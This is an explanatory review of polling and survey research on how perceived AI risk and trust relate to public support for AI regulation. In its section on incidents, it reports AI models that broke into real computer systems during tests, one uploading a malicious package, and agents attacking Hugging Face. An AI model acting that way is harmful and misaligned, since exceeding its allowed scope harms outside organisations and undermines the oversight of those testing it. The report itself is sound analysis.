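# Public perception of AI safety and the acceptance of AI regulation

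## What it means for the public to accept AI regulation

AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments place on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns advanced AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build. Governments have taken different approaches to regulation. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the European Union stresses precaution and public authority, the United States favours innovation and market-led governance, and China combines state-led development with central political control.

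AI regulation depends on the public at several points. Legislators need votes to pass it, companies and users have to follow it, and a later government can repeal it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that a technically sound regime can still meet resistance if people distrust the institution that runs it.

AI regulations range from light to heavy. Disclosure rules require a company to tell the government or the public how it built a system. For example, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) asked Americans about a proposal to make companies tell the federal government how they trained their systems. Outside testing requires an independent examiner, such as a government auditor who can order fixes. Licensing allows only approved organisations to train or run the most capable systems, and some versions add reporting duties like those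 of a nuclear plant. A power to block releases lets an agency stop a product before anyone can use it. Bans forbid particular uses, such as deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) in campaign advertisements. Someone can support disclosure but strongly oppose licensing, so a survey answer about "regulation" in general doesn't show which of these rules the respondent had in mind.

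### Legitimacy, deserved and believed

Political theorists discuss acceptance in terms of legitimacy, which has two senses. A rule or regulator has normative legitimacy if it deserves obedience by some moral or democratic standard. It has perceived legitimacy if the people it affects believe it has the right to be obeyed. A regulator can have one without the other. The public may widely trust an agency that companies secretly control, or may be convinced that a scrupulous agency with a clear mandate from parliament is corrupt.

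The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense of legitimacy to the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority depends on people believing it is legitimate. They may believe this because the system is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. A new AI regulator has no tradition behind it and probably no revered leader, so it has to rely on people trusting its legality.

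In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political scientist Beetham (1991) called the influence of Weber's definition on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, rulers could create it through good publicity, and the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 would have been a failure of public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. In his example, British voters still believed that elections should represent them, but results drifted away from the votes cast, and the electoral system's legitimacy weakened before the public openly acknowledged it. He proposed three tests of legitimacy: power follows established rules, those rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled show consent through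 actions such as voting.

Beetham argued that asking people whether they think a power is legitimate is the wrong way to find out whether it is, because the evidence lies in laws, shared values and public acts. This is a real objection to research on AI regulation, which consists largely of surveys. A partial answer is that surveys can still record the values by which people will judge a regulator, even when it is too new for anyone to have judged it.

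Researchers who study organisations refined the perceived sense of legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which an organisation has when people find it easy to understand or take it for granted. Its widely used definition refers to actions that seem "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a society's norms. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" because it invited confusion with status and reputation, but keeps perceived appropriateness. It also notes that shoppers may take an old food company for granted while government inspectors keep re-examining it. Passive acceptance like the shoppers' is more secure, but it is hard to see how an AI regulator could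 have it yet, since people are still arguing over whether such a body should exist.

In either tradition, legitimacy makes a difference when people dislike a decision, because they need no sense of duty to follow one they like. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes people who follow decisions voluntarily because they feel they ought to. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, points out that without such people, a government must rely on costly surveillance and punishment. In AI regulation, legitimacy would be tested if an agency delayed a product that users were looking forward to.

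### Why people grant it

People may accept a decision because they had a say in it or because it works. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) takes both reasons from Abraham Lincoln's formula for democracy. Government "by the people" gives input legitimacy, meaning that citizens obey because the law expresses their own preferences. Government "for the people" gives output legitimacy, meaning that citizens obey because the state solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, and because courts and other checks stop it from abusing its power. In AI regulation, an elected legislature that debates testing provides input legitimacy, and a testing agency that keeps dangerous systems off the market provides output legitimacy. The agency's success is hard for the public to recognize, however, because nobody sees the accidents it prevents.

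*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) treats the process between the vote and the result as a separate ground for legitimacy. It judges that process by how accountable officials are, how transparent their work is, and how far they include and listen to outside groups. On the usual view, public participation (input) and results (output) can partly make up for each other, so good results may excuse limited participation. A good process cannot replace either one, but a bad process can discredit both. For example, an agency whose testers move on to jobs at the companies they tested could lose legitimacy even if every test was sound. Schmidt and Wood developed the idea for the European Union, where voters have little direct control over the officials who decide, and the same would be true of an expert AI agency.

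Psychologists have tested the effect of fair treatment directly, mostly in policing. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) reviews evidence that people see the police as legitimate when they have a voice, when decisions seem neutral, when officers treat them with respect, and when they trust the officers' motives. Perceived legitimacy predicts obedience to the law at least as well as fear of punishment does. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Hardly anyone will meet an AI inspector the way a driver meets the officer who stops her. A law on AI also binds everybody at once, and people who like the outcome of such a decision tend to call the procedure fair, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether the procedure or the outcome won them over.

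### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a law requires companies to submit each new advanced AI system to a public agency before release. The agency tests, for example, whether the system would help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody may sell or use a system that has not passed. The public's response to this law can involve at least four attitudes or acts: support for the rule, trust in the agency, compliance with the law, and trust in AI itself. A person can have any one of these without any of the others.

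- **Support for regulation.** A nurse votes for the candidate who promised the test. She expects the companies to win the agency over within a few years, doubts most of what chatbots tell her, and keeps an untested foreign one on her phone because it is free.
- **Trust in the regulator.** A retired engineer knows the agency's scientists and thinks them honest and able. He opposes the law all the same, since he considers chatbots too unreliable to be dangerous, and he runs untested systems at home to prove it.
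- **Compliance.** A manager at an AI company submits every system on time because the fine would ruin the firm. She regards the law as a waste of money and the testers as amateurs, and she would not rely on her own product for medical advice.
- **Trust in AI.** A student lets a chatbot handle his savings. He sees no need for a test, thinks officials do not understand the technology, and downloads each new system on the day it appears.

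Many people share the nurse's first two opinions. Polling summarised in *AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group Fathom, found that people overwhelmingly wanted guardrails on AI but had little confidence in either government or industry to deliver them. Researchers have begun to measure these attitudes separately. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measures Americans' support for regulation separately from their trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of German survey data from 2023, likewise distinguishes perceived risk, trust in regulatory institutions and support for legal limits.

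Evidence for one of the four kinds of acceptance is poor evidence for another. Scharpf warns that what people profess and what they do match only loosely, so a survey that finds warm feelings about a regulator does not show that people will obey it. Obedience does not show support either, because people may obey out of fear, as the manager in the example does. Scharpf gives more weight to behaviour that no authority punishes, such as turnout at elections or votes for parties that reject the system. Little such evidence exists for AI agencies, and almost everything known about public acceptance concerns stated support and trust.

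### Two claims that point in opposite directions

Two claims link safety and trust to AI regulation. The reassurance claim is that people accept regulation when they think that AI is safe and that a public body oversees it. The alarm claim is that people want regulation because they think that AI is unsafe and that private companies control it.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, come close to the reassurance claim. They argue that most people are subject to AI without choosing it, and often without knowing it. Because nobody can check every system that affects them, people can only trust or distrust the rules and enforcement around AI as a whole. Knowles and Richards therefore blame public distrust on weak rules and enforcement, and expect trust to grow once people can see that someone sets rules and punishes breaches. Their argument is theoretical and based on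 the sociology of institutions. It concerns trust in AI, and does not establish whether people who come to trust AI will keep supporting the rules.

The claim that alarm leads people to accept regulation has a simpler explanation. People want an outsider to step in when they think a technology is dangerous and its makers are unaccountable, and they see no need for it when they think the technology is harmless.

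The alarm and reassurance claims differ on the effect of perceived risk, meaning how likely and how severe a person believes the harms of AI to be. Support for regulation should be highest among the most worried people if alarm drives it, and lowest among them if reassurance does. Lundgren and Tallberg's findings fit the alarm claim. Across seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it "requires regulation", and trust in government made no significant difference. But this agreement only measures support. Nobody in the survey had to accept a regulator's decision, so the reassurance claim could still hold after a law passes.

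Public alarm may get an AI law passed, and reassurance may later help it last. A regulator that makes people feel safe would then remove the worry that led to its creation, and perhaps lose some of its political support as a result.

Surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether fear of AI leads people to accept regulation, because people who already favour regulation may describe AI as dangerous to justify their view. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read news of either an AI accident or an agency doing its job, then compare how strict a rule each group will tolerate. Beliefs about how dangerous AI is are also mixed with beliefs about who controls it. An experiment could separate the two by telling some people that a hazardous system is owned by a company and others that the same system is owned by a public laboratory. Studies that survey the same people before and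 after a law takes effect would show whether support fades as fear does. The most direct test of acceptance, as opposed to demand, would ask people about a decision that requires them to give something up.

### How to read the numbers

Sargent and colleagues asked Americans how important it was that the United States lead in AI and how much it would concern them if China led. The two answers had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale from −1 (one rises as the other falls, in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). That is a strong link for survey attitudes, but it means that differences in one answer account for about 31 percent (0.56 squared) of the variation in the other.

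A standardised coefficient comes from a regression, which relates an outcome to several predictors at once. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers spread around their average. If perceived risk had a standardised coefficient of 0.30 on support for regulation, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher would on average score 0.30 standard deviations higher on support than people who matched them on the other predictors. Neither this coefficient nor a correlation shows by itself that perceived risk causes support.

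In a conjoint experiment, people compare proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies took charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Researchers usually summarize the results with the marginal mean, which is how often people picked proposals with a given feature, averaged over every combination of the other features. People picked proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Both figures would be 50 percent if the feature made no difference. Because the features were combined at random, the gap shows the effect of this feature on people's choices. It does not mean that 56 percent of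 people prefer safety, since a marginal mean blends strong preferences with weak ones. Choosing one proposal over another also does not mean rejecting the other. When the same respondents rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular options scored above the middle of the scale.

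## How safe the public thinks AI is, and how much regulation it wants

Most Americans think AI is dangerous and developing too fast, and large majorities want the government to restrain it. The latest figures come from two national polls in the last week of September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

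Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed it. On the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, and the other 23 percent chose one of two other options or gave no answer. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the poll covered 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

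The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in the same week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job, and those who chose one split almost evenly.

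People give milder answers when a question has a middle option. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Forty percent expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 percent positive, and 31 percent equally negative and positive. They were less pessimistic about its impact on their own lives (31 percent negative, 23 percent positive). When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Much of the difference probably comes from people who expect both but had to choose one in the Quinnipiac poll. In the Pew survey, 67 percent also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly.

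Opinions also depend on what AI is used for. In surveys reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent expected a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6 percent expected a positive effect and 69 percent a negative one. In June and July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. The share who said too little was 80 percent among Democrats and 58 percent among Republicans.

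### How far the answers depend on the wording

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on the risks of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight different ways. Five questions made people choose between two stated options, and three asked whether they supported a single proposal. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

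| What the question put to voters | For oversight | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
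| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% |

A majority favoured oversight under every wording, but the size of that majority varied with the question. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the questions in full, and the one that produced 78 percent was one-sided. It described standards that would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, while the "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users and listed no benefits. The institute says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but this question mentioned no drawback of the standards. In the question that produced 59 percent, voters read that critics feared government influence over private companies and slower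 American AI development. Opponents of a real law would make the same arguments, so 59 percent is probably a better guide to how a proposal would fare in public debate.

Support for a ban varied far more, from 21 to 63 percent depending on the question. The institute asked about a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research showed that they would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Quinnipiac offered stopping until safety can be evaluated as one of four options, and 30 percent chose it. The order of preference was steadier than these shares, with standards ahead of a ban and a ban ahead of no regulation.

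Support is also somewhat lower for measures that give the government more power. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky one.

These polls are all American. In a rough international comparison, the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg found a much smaller lead for safety over innovation, about 56 to 44 percent. In the AI Policy Institute's question on safety review and AI opportunity, safety got 78 percent among voters who made a choice (69 to 19). National differences may explain some of the gap, and so may differences in method. The proposals in the experiment also differed in whether government or companies took charge, so someone who cared more about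 that could pick an innovation-first proposal because of it. The American question also named the threats a review would look for, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

### Whether rules make a technology acceptable

Questions about data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, are a more concrete test of opinion because respondents may have to live near one. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose to allow them. When the alternative to the ban was allowing data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, support for allowing them rose to 47 percent, and fewer voters were unsure.

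If voters' choices reflected their real views, this supports the reassurance claim that people accept AI when they think a public body controls it. Regulation would then help the industry build as well as satisfy people who already want it, and a company that fought all regulation might make its own expansion harder.

The 19-point fall may instead reflect the number of voters who wanted rules on AI but did not much mind data centres. In the first pairing, they had to choose the ban because it was the only option that controlled AI in any way. The content of the guardrails makes this explanation more plausible. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining, but not electricity prices, which Claims Journal identifies as the cause of the backlash against data centres. Rules about bioweapons seem unlikely to make people accept higher power bills.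 Offering some voters guardrails on AI and others a cap on local electricity prices would help to separate the two explanations.

The institute also overstates how much the guardrails increased acceptance of data centres. It writes that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept a local data center offered alongside guardrails". These shares are too high to come from the question that offered a ban, in which only 47 percent of all voters chose the guardrails. They must come from a third pairing, where the only alternative was a data centre with no rules.

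### Whether incidents move opinion

Concern about AI rose sharply between late 2022 and summer 2023 and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and 52 percent in August 2023. It was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), the full report on its February survey, shows that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026. Growing familiarity with AI seems not to have made people more or less concerned since 2023.

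In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Claims Journal also mentions a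 July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after these events. In March, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53 percent. If both polls had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, a change smaller than roughly 5 points (the square root of 3.5² + 3.5²) could be due to chance. There was no visible rise after the incidents, and the 11-point increase came before them.

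This is weak evidence that incidents do not matter. The question is about daily life, which a break-in at a software company does not affect for most people. Someone could have become much more afraid of a catastrophe over the summer and still have given the same answer. The polls were also six months apart, so good news about AI could have offset the bad. Opinion on the pace of development does not show a clear effect either. Sixty-three percent told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64 percent said much the same to AP-NORC in September. But Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, so the two results are not strictly comparable. YouGov (2026) had already found 71 percent saying "too fast" in May.

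The Annenberg surveys are better suited to detecting change, because the same 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer 2026. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42 to 39 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. But the second survey ended on 19 July, 11 days before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the two surveys show only how steady opinion was before then.

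Opposition among the same people to building data centres nearby did rise, from 49 to 61 percent in four months. In Quinnipiac's polls, it rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. Opinion about AI can therefore shift quickly when a development affects people's neighbourhoods and bills. An incident that shut down a hospital or emptied bank accounts might have a similar effect, but the break-ins of 2026 did not affect most people so directly.

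### How much weight the polls can bear

The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online. Weighting can make such a panel match the population on age, education or past vote, but it cannot guarantee that volunteers think like other people of the same age and education. The institute's results by age give some reason to doubt its panel. Concern about AI rose from 41 percent among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC, which select their panels at random, all found young adults more worried on at least one measure. In Pew's survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and older. The surveys asked different questions, so the panel may not explain the discrepancy, but the institute's findings on age deserve little confidence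 until a survey with a random sample reproduces them.

In its defence, the institute cites a 2023 check in which the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both surveys could have the same bias.

Even when a survey selects people at random, most of those invited never take part. For Pew's February survey, about 12 percent responded to the original recruitment surveys, 74 percent of those agreed to join the panel, 40 percent of those were still active, and 87 percent of the members Pew then sampled completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent. Pew weights its results for characteristics such as education, internet use and party, but people who avoid surveys may differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The published margin of error covers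 only the chance variation that comes from random sampling.

Some sponsors also want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in the development of powerful AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. A sponsor can get a favourable headline without falsifying anything by choosing which alternative to offer alongside its preferred option, as the results on a ban show. But Quinnipiac and Annenberg, both university centres, also find large majorities for more regulation, so sponsorship is more likely to inflate the majority than to create it.

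The highest figures often come from questions that invite agreement. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which is called agreement bias. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree questions all drew more than 80 percent agreement, a higher share than any option received in its forced-choice questions. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question left out how one would work and what it would cost. Another statement combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. People who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could not express both views.

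Many respondents also know little about the systems that regulators have in mind. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people in March how much they knew about AI, 34 percent said "just some" and 19 percent "hardly anything". Pew asked what kind of AI came to mind first, and 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and less than half a percent mentioned AI agents, the kind of system involved in the attack on Hugging Face. People's wishes about AI are legitimate even if they know little about it, just as most voters want aircraft engines inspected though few understand them. But low knowledge does make their answers about particular rules less reliable. Even answers to a general question were unstable in the Annenberg surveys, where people's views of AI's impact in spring and summer had a correlation of only 0.64.

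Above all, respondents can support regulation in a survey without giving anything up. None of the questions involved paying more for a service or losing one they rely on. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards does mention slower development, but that would mainly burden the companies. The 53 percent who expect AI to do them more harm than good may even see a delay as a benefit, and about half of American adults do not use chatbots at all.

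People who fear AI do not necessarily treat it as a top issue when they vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and still ranked at least two other issues higher.

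## How perceived risk and trust predict support for regulation

Fear of AI leads to support for regulation only in combination with other beliefs. A person who thinks AI could do serious harm must also doubt that companies will prevent it on their own, think that existing law leaves a gap, and expect a government to use new powers well enough to justify granting them. Someone who fears AI but considers the government incompetent may see no point in a licensing agency.

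If people reason this way, perceived risk should raise support for regulation, while trust in AI companies and in AI systems should lower it. Trust in government could raise or lower support. It makes a new regulator look more useful, but it may also lead people to assume that the government already has AI under control.

The German study *Understanding support for AI regulation* offers some evidence that support for legal requirements depends strongly on whether people consider current policy adequate, and also on their politics. It uses a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Seeing benefits in AI does not seem to weaken support for regulation. *What governs attitudes towards AI* (2023), which surveyed 3,524 American adults, reports that perceived benefit influenced attitudes to the use of AI but not to its governance.

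### An American survey of risk and trust

Bullock and colleagues tested most of these links by surveying 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. The respondents came from online panels and roughly matched the census on age, education, income and other characteristics.

The survey measured support for two kinds of policy on scales from 1 to 7. The measure of support for slowing AI down combined three questions about public campaigns to slow development, government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (scored in reverse). The measure of support for bans combined questions about banning AI that is smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing down and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

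Perceived risk was respondents' average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Trust in AI was their average agreement with statements of trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Trust in AI companies combined a general rating with questions on whether AI's creators put safety over profits and can control every version of their systems. Trust in government combined a general rating with two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

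Bullock and colleagues then ran three regressions for each policy, adding predictors each time. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in support for slowing down and 6 percent for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28 and 20 percent, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46 percent. The table gives each predictor's raw correlation with support, followed by its standardised coefficient without and with perceived risk in the regression.

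| Predictor | Slowing down: correlation | Slowing down: trust only | Slowing down: trust and risk | Bans: correlation | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
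| Perceived risk | +0.60 | – | +0.49 | +0.64 | – | +0.59 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. With trust and background held constant, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing down and about 1 point higher on support for bans.

Adding perceived risk to the regression reduced the coefficients for trust in AI by half or more. The coefficient for trust in companies also halved for support for slowing down AI, and was no longer distinguishable from zero for support for bans. The coefficients for trust in government fell by 30 to 40 percent. People who trust AI companies may want fewer restrictions partly because they think AI is less dangerous, as Bullock and colleagues suggest. But people who already fear AI may also come to distrust its makers, or a general like or dislike of AI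 may affect all their answers. A survey conducted at a single time can't distinguish between these three explanations.

The coefficients for perceived risk are probably somewhat too high. The questions on risk and on bans were all agree-or-disagree statements, so agreement bias would raise scores on both. The measure of support for slowing down includes one reversed statement, which offsets some of this bias, and its link with risk is a little weaker. The questions also overlap in content, since a person who says that AI is likely to cause human extinction has already given a reason for a ban. Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single underlying factor could explain the answers and found that it accounted for 37 percent of the variation. This is below the 50 percent that researchers usually treat as a warning, but Bullock and colleagues describe the test as only suggestive.

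### Why trust in government changes sign

Higher trust in government did not go with support for regulation in the raw data, although Bullock and colleagues conclude that it does. The government index had almost no correlation with support for either policy. On the one direct question about trust in governments, Americans with higher trust tended to be less keen on restricting AI, with correlations of −0.28 for slowing it down and −0.20 for bans.

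The sign changes because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. The government index had a correlation of 0.50 with trust in AI companies and 0.39 with trust in AI, and both kinds of trust go with opposition to restrictions. The regression removes their influence by comparing people who differ in how much they trust the government but not in how much they trust AI companies or AI.

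A simplified calculation with only two predictors, trust in government and trust in companies, shows how this happens. The standardised coefficient for government on support for slowing down would be

(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ +0.21.

The numerator is the raw correlation of −0.05 minus the part that comes from trust in companies. The denominator adjusts for the overlap between the two kinds of trust. The result is already close to the published +0.23, which also controls for trust in AI and people's backgrounds. Statisticians call this suppression because one predictor hides another's relationship with the outcome.

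The correlation and the coefficient are both correct. The correlation describes what people who trust the government tend to think about slowing AI down, while the coefficient compares support between people who differ only in their trust in government. The coefficient therefore does not imply that support for regulation will grow as public confidence recovers. If all three kinds of trust rose by one standard deviation, the trust-only regression would predict that support for slowing AI down falls by 0.41 standard deviations (0.23 − 0.27 − 0.37).

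Another problem with the government index is that two of its three questions do not measure trust. They ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. A person can distrust a government and still believe it has this power. The answers suggest that many people do, since the average was 3.09 on the trust question and about 4.8 on each question about power.

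Bullock and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the trust question alone. The government coefficient stayed positive and significant but fell to 0.09 for both policies in the trust-only regression, and to 0.08 with perceived risk included. More than half of the original trust-only coefficient seems to come from the belief that governments can regulate AI. This fits the idea that people want rules when they expect them to work, and leaves only a small role for trust in the ordinary sense.

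Suppose Anna and Ben have the same background and average trust in AI. Both score one standard deviation above average on trust in government, but Anna scores one below average on trust in AI companies and Ben scores one above. The trust-only regression predicts that Anna's support for slowing down is 0.50 standard deviations above average (0.23 + 0.27) and Ben's is 0.04 below (0.23 − 0.27), a gap of about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. The gap is smaller for bans, with Anna 0.31 above average and Ben 0.09 above. If they also see the same risk in AI, the gap on slowing down shrinks by about half, with Anna 0.30 above average and Ben 0.02 above.

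Given the correlation of 0.50 between the two kinds of trust, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, only about 2 percent of Americans would trust the government more than the companies by as wide a margin as Anna does. People like Ben are more common, and most of them would also trust AI itself, which would further lower their support for regulation.

### A different result in seven countries

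Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker link between perceived risk and support for regulation, and hardly any link between trust and support. Their respondents' average agreement that AI "requires regulation" was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared groups within each country, holding other characteristics equal, in an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance.

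People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who answered all three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than the rest. High trust in government added 0.12 points and high trust in technology firms 0.13, but either figure could be due to chance. The most educated group scored 0.66 points above the least educated, and the richest 0.62 above the poorest, which are about as large as the difference for perceived risk.

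The Future of Life Institute (2025) likewise reports that Americans who know more about what AI can do are more likely to support stronger regulation, perhaps because they have a clearer idea of what could go wrong. In the seven-country survey, the link between knowledge and support may also reflect how carefully people answered. About 39 percent of respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end. Careless respondents would get more facts wrong and give more lukewarm answers about regulation, which would make knowledge and support appear linked.

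Perceived risk and support for regulation correlated at only 0.11 across the seven countries, compared with 0.60 or more in the American survey. Lundgren and Tallberg measured risk with a single question that ran from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so people who saw AI as both had no good answer. The middle option was "neither an opportunity nor a risk", and those who chose it supported regulation less than either the optimists or the pessimists. They may have had little interest in AI. Because support dips in the middle, a straight-line measure like the correlation understates the link.

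Differences between countries also lower the figure. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulation, with an average of 5.59, which doesn't fit the claim that alarm about AI predicts such support. But they also rated every proposal in the conjoint experiment higher than other respondents did, so they may just use the upper end of a scale more freely.

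Both studies' results on trust in government are consistent with a small positive effect on support for regulation, so they disagree less than they seem to. Bullock and colleagues' coefficient of 0.08 for the single trust question implies that people two standard deviations apart in trust would differ by 0.16 standard deviations in support. The high-trust and low-trust groups in the seven-country survey were probably about that far apart in trust, and they differed by 0.08 standard deviations in support, with a margin of error from about −0.02 to +0.17.

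The studies conflict on trust in companies. Americans who trusted companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down, even after Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such pattern in the seven countries they studied. When they looked only at whether people agreed at all that AI requires regulation, those with high trust in technology firms had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing than those with low trust, a statistically significant difference.

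Three differences between the surveys could explain the conflict:

- **Date.** More than two years separate the surveys. By the end of 2025 the American government itself favoured market-led governance of AI, so trusting it may no longer have gone with wanting strict rules. This could explain a change in the effect of trust in government, but it is less clear why trust in companies would stop mattering.
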